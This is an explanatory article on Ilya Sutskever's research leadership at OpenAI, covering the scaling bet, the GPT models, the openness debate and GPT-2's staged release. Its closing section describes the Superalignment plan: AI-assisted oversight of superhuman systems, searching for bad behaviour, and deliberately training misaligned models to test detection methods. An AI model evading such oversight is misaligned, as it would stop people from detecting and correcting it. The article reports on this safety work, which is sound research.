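# Ilya Sutskever's research leadership at OpenAI, 2015 to 2023

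## How did Sutskever come to lead research at OpenAI, and what did the job involve?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company OpenAI in December 2015 and led or helped lead its research for the next eight years. OpenAI began as a small nonprofit laboratory, and by the end of 2023 it had built the GPT series of language models and the chatbot ChatGPT. By then Sutskever had been research director and then chief scientist, and had also served on the board. He was still chief scientist when Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he was leaving.

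Much of what outsiders know about those years comes from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026 and made private emails and sworn testimony public. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, arguing that they had abandoned its charitable mission. Most of the witnesses, including Sutskever, had money or reputation at stake, so emails from the time deserve more weight than recollections a decade later.

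### Work before OpenAI

Sutskever's reputation in 2015 rested largely on two results about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers learned from data. These numbers are called parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. In training, the network makes a prediction about an example, an algorithm calculates the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it, and the process repeats, often many millions of times. This takes a lot of calculation. Researchers use "compute" to mean both the amount of calculation and the hardware that does it, usually a large number of GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel.

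The first result was AlexNet, which Sutskever built in 2012 at the University of Toronto with Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow doctoral student, and Geoffrey Hinton, their supervisor. AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million parameters, and the three researchers trained it on 1.2 million labelled images for five or six days, using two GPUs made for video games. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet learned which visual features to look for, while most rival programs used features designed by people. Removing any one of its middle layers made it less accurate, and the researchers expected further gains from faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone. Hinton has since said that Sutskever thought they should attempt the project and Krizhevsky made it work.

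Google hired all three in 2013. At Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, Sutskever worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, which they published in 2014. Neural networks then handled tasks poorly when the input and output varied in length, as in translation. Their model used two networks. The first read an English sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second turned that list into a French sentence, also word by word. Each model had 384 million parameters, over six times as many as AlexNet. Five models combined scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. The best system of the time still did better, but the new method had almost no built-in knowledge of grammar, and deeper versions of the network clearly beat shallower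 ones.

Someone who had worked on both projects would understandably come to trust large networks, because the same general approach had worked on images and then on language, and more layers helped in both cases. Sutskever drew roughly this lesson in a July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman, writing that neural networks "were right all along" and had only lacked modern hardware. The two papers alone don't support so strong a conclusion, because AlexNet also depended on several new training tricks and neither project tested how far the gains would continue as networks grew.

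### Recruitment

Altman proposed the laboratory before anyone had been chosen to run it. In May 2015, as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. In June he proposed starting with seven to ten people and said that at some point they would find someone to run the team, who "probably shouldn't be on the governance board." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces these emails.

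Sutskever became involved in the plan at a dinner in California that year with Musk, Altman, Brockman (formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe) and others. According to University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, the proposal for a nonprofit laboratory came out of the conversation at that dinner. By 20 November Altman's view of the job had changed. In an email that OpenAI has also published, he told Musk that the board would consist of the two of them and Sutskever, and that two outsiders would join later.

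Who persuaded Sutskever to leave Google became a point of dispute at the trial. Musk has long claimed much of the credit. Fortune (2023) quotes a podcast interview in which he called it "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had," and describes the contest as a big reason for the end of his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Brockman gave the jury a different account. Local News Matters reported his testimony that Sutskever would commit to leaving and then waver, that the two of them talked several times, and that Sutskever finally agreed in a last-minute text message to him. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) quotes Sutskever as crediting "a big team effort" by Musk, Brockman, Altman and others.

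The emails of 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, fit Brockman's account of how Sutskever's recruitment ended. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. Musk asked whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes" and offered to telephone anyone who was wavering. Altman replied at 12:15: "yes committed committed. just gave his word." He expected the news to go out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time. If his email's time stamp is also Pacific, OpenAI secured its head of research little more than an hour before the planned announcement. Musk evidently had to ask, so someone else took Sutskever's final answer, but Musk's money and fame may well have been what made the offer credible in the preceding months.

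The amount of money Sutskever turned down is less certain. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), a blog's account of his testimony, gives Google's offer as $6 million a year to work for DeepMind. Sutskever was at Google Brain, a separate group, so either the offer involved a move within Google or the blog confused the two groups. The emails contain no figure for him, but they suggest that his offer was unusual. In February 2016 Brockman was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, another Google researcher, and worried about what would happen if Google began "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya." Goodfellow was then earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding members, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, about a fifth of the $6 million reported for Sutskever.

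OpenAI's standard salary for its founding team was $175,000, which it raised by $100,000 the day after the launch. Brockman's email lists Sutskever, Trevor Blackwell and Brockman himself as special cases, exempt from the standard salary, and OpenAI's tax return for 2016 reported paying Sutskever about $1.9 million. If the $6 million figure is right, he took a large pay cut, though a smaller one than the standard salary would have meant.

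### The titles, and who else held research posts

Sutskever joined OpenAI as research director. The announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December, with Brockman and Sutskever as its named authors, reads: "OpenAI's research director is Ilya Sutskever." Fortune (2015) used the same title that day. The founders had settled on it weeks earlier. YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, a draft that Brockman sent to Musk on 22 November, when the project still carried Y Combinator's name, lists Sutskever as research director nearly three weeks before he agreed to join. The draft partly reflected what the founders hoped for. It also lists Keith Adams as a founding member, but he is missing from the final version. Many later accounts have Sutskever arriving as chief scientist. Fortune (2023), for instance, describes Musk as persuading him to join in that role in 2015.

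The announcement names no chief executive. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and both had other companies to run. That left Sutskever, the research director, and Brockman, the chief technology officer, as the two senior people whose main job was OpenAI.

Sutskever's title had changed to chief scientist by March 2019, when OpenAI used it in announcing its new for-profit arm. The exact date is unclear because there seems to have been no separate announcement. More importantly, Altman became chief executive in 2019, and OpenAI gave a series of other people formal responsibility for research.

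| Person | Posts with a say over research | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director, then chief scientist | From December 2015; chief scientist by March 2019, until May 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer, then president | From December 2015; president from May 2022 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of the safety team, research director, then vice-president of research | Joined in 2016; left at the end of 2020 |
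| Mira Murati | Senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships, then chief technology officer | From December 2020; chief technology officer from May 2022 |
| Bob McGrew | Vice-president of research | Joined in 2017; vice-president by 2023 |
| Jakub Pachocki | Director of research, then chief scientist | Joined in 2017; succeeded Sutskever in May 2024 |

Amodei thus took over Sutskever's first title, research director, and held it under him. A reasonable reading is that the title combined scientific leadership with responsibility for the staff while OpenAI was small, and that the company later split the two, leaving Sutskever with the science. Amodei shared that scientific leadership. When he left, OpenAI said in its announcement that he and Sutskever had together led the setting of research direction. From December 2020 the most senior executive with "research" in her title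 was Murati, whose background was in engineering and product work.

### What the work consisted of

"Leading research" can mean choosing what to work on, hiring people, managing them, or doing the science oneself. The evidence that Sutskever did so is stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence of Sutskever's role is strongest for the choice of research direction, at least in the early years. When Musk suggested in February 2016 that linking many neural networks together might be most of the answer to AI, Sutskever replied with a list of the problems that would remain, including learning without labelled examples and carrying knowledge from one task to another. From June 2017 he sent Musk regular research updates. They covered a program for the video game Dota 2, a robotic hand, software for learning new games quickly, and training in which AI systems improve by competing with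 one another. They also included a plan for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

These updates contain deadlines, so it is possible to check some of them. Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version of Dota 2 within a month. Its program beat an elite human player in August, a result that Piedmont Exedra reports him calling "a big public accomplishment." The other forecasts went less well. In July he expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube that September, and OpenAI showed one doing it in October 2019. He also promised a complete solution by the end of August to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so as to fool a network. Researchers were still working on that problem years later. He was, it seems, much better at picking a promising line of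 work than at saying how long it would take. (Musk was a donor whom OpenAI was about to ask for far more money, which can't have encouraged caution.)

The updates show that Sutskever spoke for the research programme, but they are weaker evidence that he decided what was in it, because he nearly always writes "we" and Brockman is on almost every message. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, summarised a long conversation with the two men. She wrote that both were confident they could build up the software and machine-learning side of the organisation, but unsure about hardware.

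Sutskever's main contribution to hiring may have been his presence at OpenAI. Musk called him the "linchpin for OpenAI being successful", according to Fortune, and told Altman that December that the whole purpose of the launch was "to attract top talent." The presence of a well-known scientist who had just turned down Google gave other scientists a strong reason to join. Sutskever also set hiring targets. His July 2017 plan would have taken OpenAI from 55 people to 80 by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020, because he thought it was now short of "smart people trying out ideas." Brockman handled the practical side of recruitment. He drafted the offer letters and emailed Musk with questions about pay, copying Altman but not Sutskever.

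Management is the least documented part of Sutskever's job. According to the 2017 plan, OpenAI had learned how to organise its existing team, but the plan does not identify who organised it. Later evidence comes mostly from disputes. In his sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever faults Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's wish to run all of research, and says that Altman later told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is one side's account, and Sutskever admitted he did not know Amodei's conditions precisely. If he is right, control over OpenAI's researchers was unsettled for much of his time as the company's most senior scientist.

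Sutskever kept publishing research with colleagues throughout this period and is listed as an author on the main GPT papers. Authorship can mean anything from contributing the central idea to general supervision, and OpenAI's author lists soon grew long.

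## How much of the scaling bet and the GPT series was Sutskever's doing?

Around 2017 OpenAI began putting its money and staff into much larger models and training runs, expecting this to make its AI more capable. This scaling bet led to the GPT series, and many accounts give Sutskever much of the credit for both. His emails confirm that he was arguing hard for more compute by mid-2017. But he expected the gains to come from AI that learned by competing in simulated worlds. Other people at OpenAI supplied much of the evidence and engineering that made the bet work for language.

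### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas." He thought top people produced such ideas, and that large clusters of computers were "very worth getting" but played "a less important role." He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell yet. OpenAI did look for hardware that year. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes draft terms from September 2016 under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of compute for $10 million. Altman handled that negotiation.

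By 12 June 2017 Sutskever's emphasis had changed. "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," he wrote in his first regular update to Musk, which OpenAI later published. He gave no calculation for the 95%, but explained his reasoning. A laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments side by side or one big experiment fast. Until recently only the first had worked well, because researchers couldn't efficiently train a single network on hundreds of chips. Sutskever thought running many experiments was a weak advantage, so a university group with a few GPUs could still compete with Google. Now several groups had learned to combine hundreds of chips, so a single experiment could be 100 times bigger without taking much longer. By his estimate, the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown 10 to 100 times. He wanted ten times as many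 GPUs within two months.

A month later, on 12 July, he added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When an experiment takes longer, he argued, researchers lose track of what they were testing and can't improve it quickly, and when it takes less time, they choose a bigger model. He concluded that hardware speed limits which models anyone explores, so a laboratory with faster hardware can find things that others can't. Sutskever compared this to physics, where no amount of cleverness makes up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

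In the email, he proposed a budget based on this. He wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and should get 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run it for a year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, but he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

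The seven-to-ten-day rule describes Sutskever's own best-known results fairly well. AlexNet took five or six days to train, and the translation model took about ten. But the rule already fit newer work poorly. Three months before the email, he had co-written a paper on a language model that took about a month to train.

The July email still lists missing ideas. Sutskever wanted to know how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, how to make it curious, and how it could discover underlying causes. His view had changed since 2016, when he expected talented people to supply such ideas. In 2017 he expected them to come from talented people with enough hardware, but he was not yet arguing that a bigger version of an existing model would be enough.

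### Dota 2

Much of this confidence came from a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained it mainly through self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against copies of itself. The program plays a game, an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that choices followed by rewards become more likely, and the updated version plays again. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the game never becomes too easy. In June 2017, Sutskever called self-play "magical" because a few simple rules could produce very complex strategies, which he described as getting "something out of nothing."

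At that point, each experiment on a simplified version of the game, with one player on each side, used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever predicted that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Others at OpenAI seem to have expected to need new methods too. After the one-against-one victory that August, OpenAI wrote in *More on Dota 2* that it would have to "further push the limits of AI" to solve the five-player version.

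OpenAI Five, the five-player program, mostly needed scale. According to an OpenAI post quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision*, the training system used 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and the team reached a high level of play "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations upon starting the project." Sutskever's forecast of larger experiments was right and, if anything, too cautious, since the number of cores had grown more than a hundredfold.

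In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the network had about 159 million parameters and trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the team counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. It could play with only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided which equipment to buy.

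The same experiments show some limits of scale. Making the training batches eight times larger, with correspondingly more hardware, made early learning only about 2.5 times faster. Retraining the program from scratch with the final design took about a fifth of the original compute, and the new version beat the old one more than 98% of the time. Much of the original compute had gone into working out the right design, which fits Sutskever's July argument better than it fits a simple belief in size.

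Sutskever's part in the Dota project itself looks modest. According to Lawler and Lopatto's (2026) live blog of the trial, Brockman testified that focusing on Dota was his own idea. He also credited Pachocki with the first trained bot, which ran on 16 processor cores. The team then doubled the cores every week, and Brockman said the program got twice as good each time: "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did." That rate of improvement is hard to reconcile with the later measurements, but the paper's statement of contributions supports his account of who did the work. It credits Pachocki and his colleague Szymon Sidor with setting the research direction throughout, including the first demonstration that large-scale computing helped. It lists Sutskever only as one of 16 people who developed the one-against-one system.

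Sutskever's larger contribution was probably to turn this team's findings into a general argument for buying hardware and to make that argument to the person with the money.

### The forecasts of July 2017

In the July email, Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved," AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test. Robotics was nowhere near solved by July 2020. AI reached the mathematical and programming milestones, but years late. He came closest with chatbots, since by mid-2020 GPT-3 could hold a plausible conversation for a while.

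He also expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000 times. Nvidia's leading 2022 chip was roughly eight times as fast as its leading 2017 chip at the kind of arithmetic neural networks use. Training runs grew far more than that, mainly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer, which made scaling much more expensive than the email implied. By 2023 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Not all of that went on hardware, but $10 billion for AGI now looks far too low.

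His boldest forecast was that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm after two to four more years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation," where AI systems compete with one another. This put the arrival of AGI between 2023 and 2025, with self-play as the route. Sutskever evidently doesn't think this happened. In a November 2025 interview, summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he said that making AI models another 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do.

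Sutskever had a sustained interest in self-play. That autumn he, Pachocki, Sidor and two others published a paper on simulated bodies that learned complex skills by fighting each other. Yet OpenAI got its most capable general systems of the period by training models to predict text. The June and July updates, which OpenAI published with some passages blacked out, contain almost nothing about text prediction in their published form. Sutskever was right about the value of compute, but he misjudged where it would first produce results.

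### How compute led to a for-profit company

Neither donations nor a $12 million equipment budget would cover exponentially growing spending. Sutskever said so in the July email, calling funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control." The next day, Brockman texted Zilis that Musk now doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk. On 21 July, Brockman proposed adding a for-profit company for research and hardware, starting in 2018.

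Sutskever told the story slightly differently at the trial. He testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that the Dota victory in August 2017 led to the "realization" that OpenAI would "need a big computer," one comparable to the human brain with its billions of neurons. The founders then discussed "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting it, including for-profit structures. His emails show that he had reached this conclusion at least two months before the victory. The win probably made the need for a big computer urgent and gave the founders something to show investors.

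In August and September they were discussing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to The Mendocino Voice. The talks broke down over who would control the new company, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm only in 2019, after Musk had left. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023 and built custom supercomputers for OpenAI. Altman went further than Sutskever in court, arguing that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This argument was central to OpenAI's defence. The 2017 emails show that Sutskever and Brockman sincerely thought they needed far more money, but they can't show that no other structure would have raised it.

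Sutskever said the difference between OpenAI's models in 2017 and 2024 was "like the difference between an ant and a cat." Compute was only one of the things that had changed between those models.

### The language models

OpenAI's work on language began as a smaller project. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no labels for sentiment, but found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This "sentiment neuron" alone classified film reviews correctly 92.3% of the time, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9%. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

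The result mattered because the network had learned something about meaning merely by getting better at prediction. But its performance levelled off at what the researchers called a "capacity ceiling." On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, a ten-thousandfold increase in labelled examples improved accuracy by little more than 1%, and a much simpler method based on counting phrases did slightly better. The researchers partly blamed the narrow training data, since product reviews contain little about hospitality. Training on broader text was an obvious next step.

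GPT, published in June 2018, was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. It replaced the older type of network with the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017. A transformer relates each word directly to others in the passage and can process many words at once during training, so it makes better use of GPUs. OpenAI first trained GPT to predict the next word, a stage known as pretraining, and then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. OpenAI followed it in February 2019 with GPT-2, which it trained on about 8 million web pages and released in stages. Without training on the particular tests, GPT-2 set records on 7 of 8 standard measures of text prediction.

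| Work | Largest model | Sutskever's credit | Others with leading credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (April 2017) | About 80 million parameters | Last of 3 authors | Alec Radford, first author |
| GPT (June 2018) | 117 million | Last of 4 | Radford, first author |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1.5 billion | Last of 6, marked as equal with Dario Amodei | Radford and Jeffrey Wu, marked as equal |
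| Scaling laws (January 2020) | 1.5 billion | Not an author; thanked for comments | Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | 30th of 31 | Tom Brown, first author; Amodei, last |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Undisclosed | Additional leadership | Jakub Pachocki, overall lead for pretraining |

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was the largest and riskiest part of the bet, and the best argument for it came from a paper that Sutskever didn't write. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked with McCandlish, Amodei and others to train transformers of many sizes. They measured each one's loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a remarkably regular curve as the models grew:

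loss ∝ N^−0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. According to the formula, a tenfold increase in N multiplies loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of about 16%. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters are a 13-fold increase on GPT's 117 million, for which the formula predicts a fall of about 18%. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the predicted fall is about 30%. Each further tenfold increase costs far more than the one before but lowers loss by the same proportion.

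These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of the three models, which had different training data. The formula also assumes enough data and training time, and in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that OpenAI had underestimated how much data large models should be trained on. Nobody can predict from a 30% lower loss which new abilities a model will have. Still, the curve gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 would be worth its cost, whereas before it had mostly had a run of encouraging results to go on.

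GPT-3 could often perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4%, against 68% for the best earlier system. By GPT-4, OpenAI was using scaling curves to predict the model's final loss from much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers.

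### Dividing the credit

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. By this convention, Radford was the main inventor of the GPT method and Sutskever was its senior scientific backer. The author order doesn't show how much that backing involved. Author lists also leave out decisions such as who got GPUs, and at OpenAI those decisions may have mattered as much as anything in the papers.

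The GPT-3 paper's contribution statement describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up generative models who had advised several of the researchers, including Radford. It credits Amodei with designing and leading the research, Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and Radford with first showing that language models could learn from examples in a prompt. Colleagues wrote the statement in 2020, while dividing credit among 31 people, so it is better evidence of Sutskever's influence than most later tributes. It suggests that he helped start the bet on scaling but had a much smaller part in carrying it out.

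Outsiders have tended to give Sutskever more credit but fewer specifics. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, calls him "one of the architects behind the GPT models" in its profile of him as a fellow, *Dr Ilya Sutskever FRS*. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) describes him as "instrumental in developing OpenAI's technology." Both descriptions are fair, but neither identifies a decision he made that someone else would not have.

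Sutskever's share therefore seems to have been greatest before 2020. He was making the case for compute in 2017, when OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he put his name and seniority behind Radford's language work while it was still a side project. Amodei and Kaplan have a stronger claim to credit for the decision to build a model as large as GPT-3, and Pachocki for the training of GPT-4. Sutskever's own chronology roughly fits this, since in the 2025 interview he dated the "age of scaling" from 2020, three years after his emails to Musk.

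### Reasoning

Sutskever also has some credit for OpenAI's later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper from May 2023, compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. One used only whether the final answer was right, while the other used people's ratings of about 800,000 individual steps. OpenAI then had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used each judging model to pick the best. The one trained on individual steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other.

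Hunter Lightman was the first of the ten authors, Sutskever the ninth, and Karl Cobbe the last. Sutskever had already left OpenAI when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the company listed him among about twenty "foundational contributors." Pachocki was one of the project's leaders.

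## What did Sutskever do for safety, and did it change OpenAI's priorities?

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever argued in an email that the laboratory should share less of its work as it got closer to building AGI. He still defended that view in 2023. But safety became his main research subject only in July 2023, and OpenAI closed the safety team he led ten months later.

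### The case for becoming less open

The email responded to a critic who had told Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The critic, whose name is hidden in the published version, had also linked to a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

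Sutskever began by summarising the blog post's argument. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for anyone to correct mistakes (a "hard takeoff"), and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

Sutskever accepted the conclusion that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though he didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." But he thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

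That March, in draft answers for a Wired fact-checker, Brockman argued for spreading AI widely. If many agents had similar capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The two arguments differ mostly over how fast AI would advance. In a slow takeoff, other laboratories would have time to respond to a dangerous system, but in a hard takeoff, the first such system might advance too quickly for any of them to respond.

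The public had heard little of this. In the launch announcement, which Sutskever co-wrote, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, but did not mention ever stopping. When the email came out in March 2024, TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* argued that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. It contrasted the email with OpenAI's founding document, which said that the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable."

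OpenAI had released the email itself in response to Musk's lawsuit. In a post that named Sutskever as one of five authors, OpenAI (2024) argued that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI, that Musk had understood this, and that OpenAI served the public by making its tools widely available. The post's main text quoted the email but stopped just before the remark about recruitment.

OpenAI has a good case on the first two points. The words "when applicable" left room for exceptions, and before the launch Altman had already planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But OpenAI didn't answer the complaint about recruitment. Some researchers probably accepted lower pay partly because OpenAI promised to publish, and they may not have known that its research director expected this to be temporary.

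### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI acted on such concerns in February 2019, when it released a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, which were much more ordinary dangers than a hard takeoff.

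In May, OpenAI released a 345-million-parameter version and gave selected partners access to larger ones. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August and the full model in November. OpenAI spaced out the releases to give people time to study how each version was used before a stronger one came out.

The studies found fairly little reason for alarm. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the previous version's 6.72. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model. That finding could only cover the smaller versions, since the public didn't yet have the largest.

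Critics disliked how OpenAI had handled GPT-2's release. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Withholding the model could only delay the spread of similar ones. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a similar model for about $20.

Sutskever's part in the decision is unclear. He put his name to the policy as the last of seven authors on the February post, but he isn't among the eight listed on the May update. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy, are listed on both, which suggests that others ran the release once it was under way.

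### What Sutskever said about AGI

The month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI created its for-profit arm, and Sutskever and Brockman explained their thinking in a joint essay, *The OpenAI Mission*. They worried that AGI would pursue goals its operator had specified badly, that malicious people would subvert it, and that the economy would grow out of control without improving people's lives. They argued for dealing with these risks before AGI exists because powerful systems are hard to change after release, citing the difficulty of adding security to the internet.

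In his best-known remark, Sutskever wrote on Twitter on 9 February 2022 that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious." He gave no argument for it, and many researchers dismissed the idea. He explained more in an April 2023 talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He said consciousness is probably a matter of degree, decreasing gradually from people to dogs, mice and then insects, and that a very tired or drunk person may have less of it than usual.

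He also proposed a test in which researchers would train an AI on data that never mentions consciousness, then describe the idea to it and see whether it recognised the experience as its own. He said nobody could run this experiment yet because neural networks needed far too much data. The test also shows a problem with the 2022 remark. OpenAI's models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about inner experience, so nothing they said about themselves could have counted as evidence under his proposal.

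In March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or methods. Vincent, a reporter for The Verge, asked Sutskever why the company had changed its approach to sharing research. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He expected it to be obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. The admission was slightly odd, since in 2016 he had privately expected the openness to end.

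By Sutskever's own account, competition had done more than his 2016 argument to close OpenAI's research. He told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for the secrecy, and at Stanford he called the current stage "the competitive phase." He expected safety to become the main reason as models became more capable, and gave the example of an AI that could set up and run a biology laboratory by itself. He also accepted that outside researchers would learn useful things from studying the models, and pointed to OpenAI's programme for giving academics access.

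Sutskever wanted governments to set rules for training more powerful networks, including careful evaluation and a forecast of what each network could do. He preferred to say that progress should be "sensible" and avoided saying that it should slow down.

Accounts of how he spoke to colleagues are more dramatic and rest mostly on anonymous sources. Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, quotes him telling his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." According to people who were present, he thought governments would want the technology so badly that OpenAI's scientists would need protection, and he said that going into the bunker would be optional. The Atlantic reported in November 2023, also from unnamed sources, that he had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI at a retreat for OpenAI's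 leaders. These stories suggest that he took the arrival of AGI very seriously, but they are weak evidence of how OpenAI spent its money.

### The Superalignment team

Sutskever's largest commitment to safety came on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team led by him and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike asked how people could align AI much smarter than themselves. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

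OpenAI aligned ChatGPT mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Sutskever did not co-write the 2017 paper that developed this method for neural networks, though Leike and Amodei did. The method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody could reliably check a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman system, so Leike and Sutskever expected the method to fail on such systems.

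The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Other AI systems would help people judge its work and search for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. It intended to start by aligning the first automated researcher, which people would have to do without that researcher's help.

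Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and counted persuading other experts as part of solving them. OpenAI promised to give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." It also said that Sutskever had made this work "his core research focus."

The team was partly a reorganisation. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined it. The main additions were the promised compute, researchers from other teams and the chief scientist's authority.

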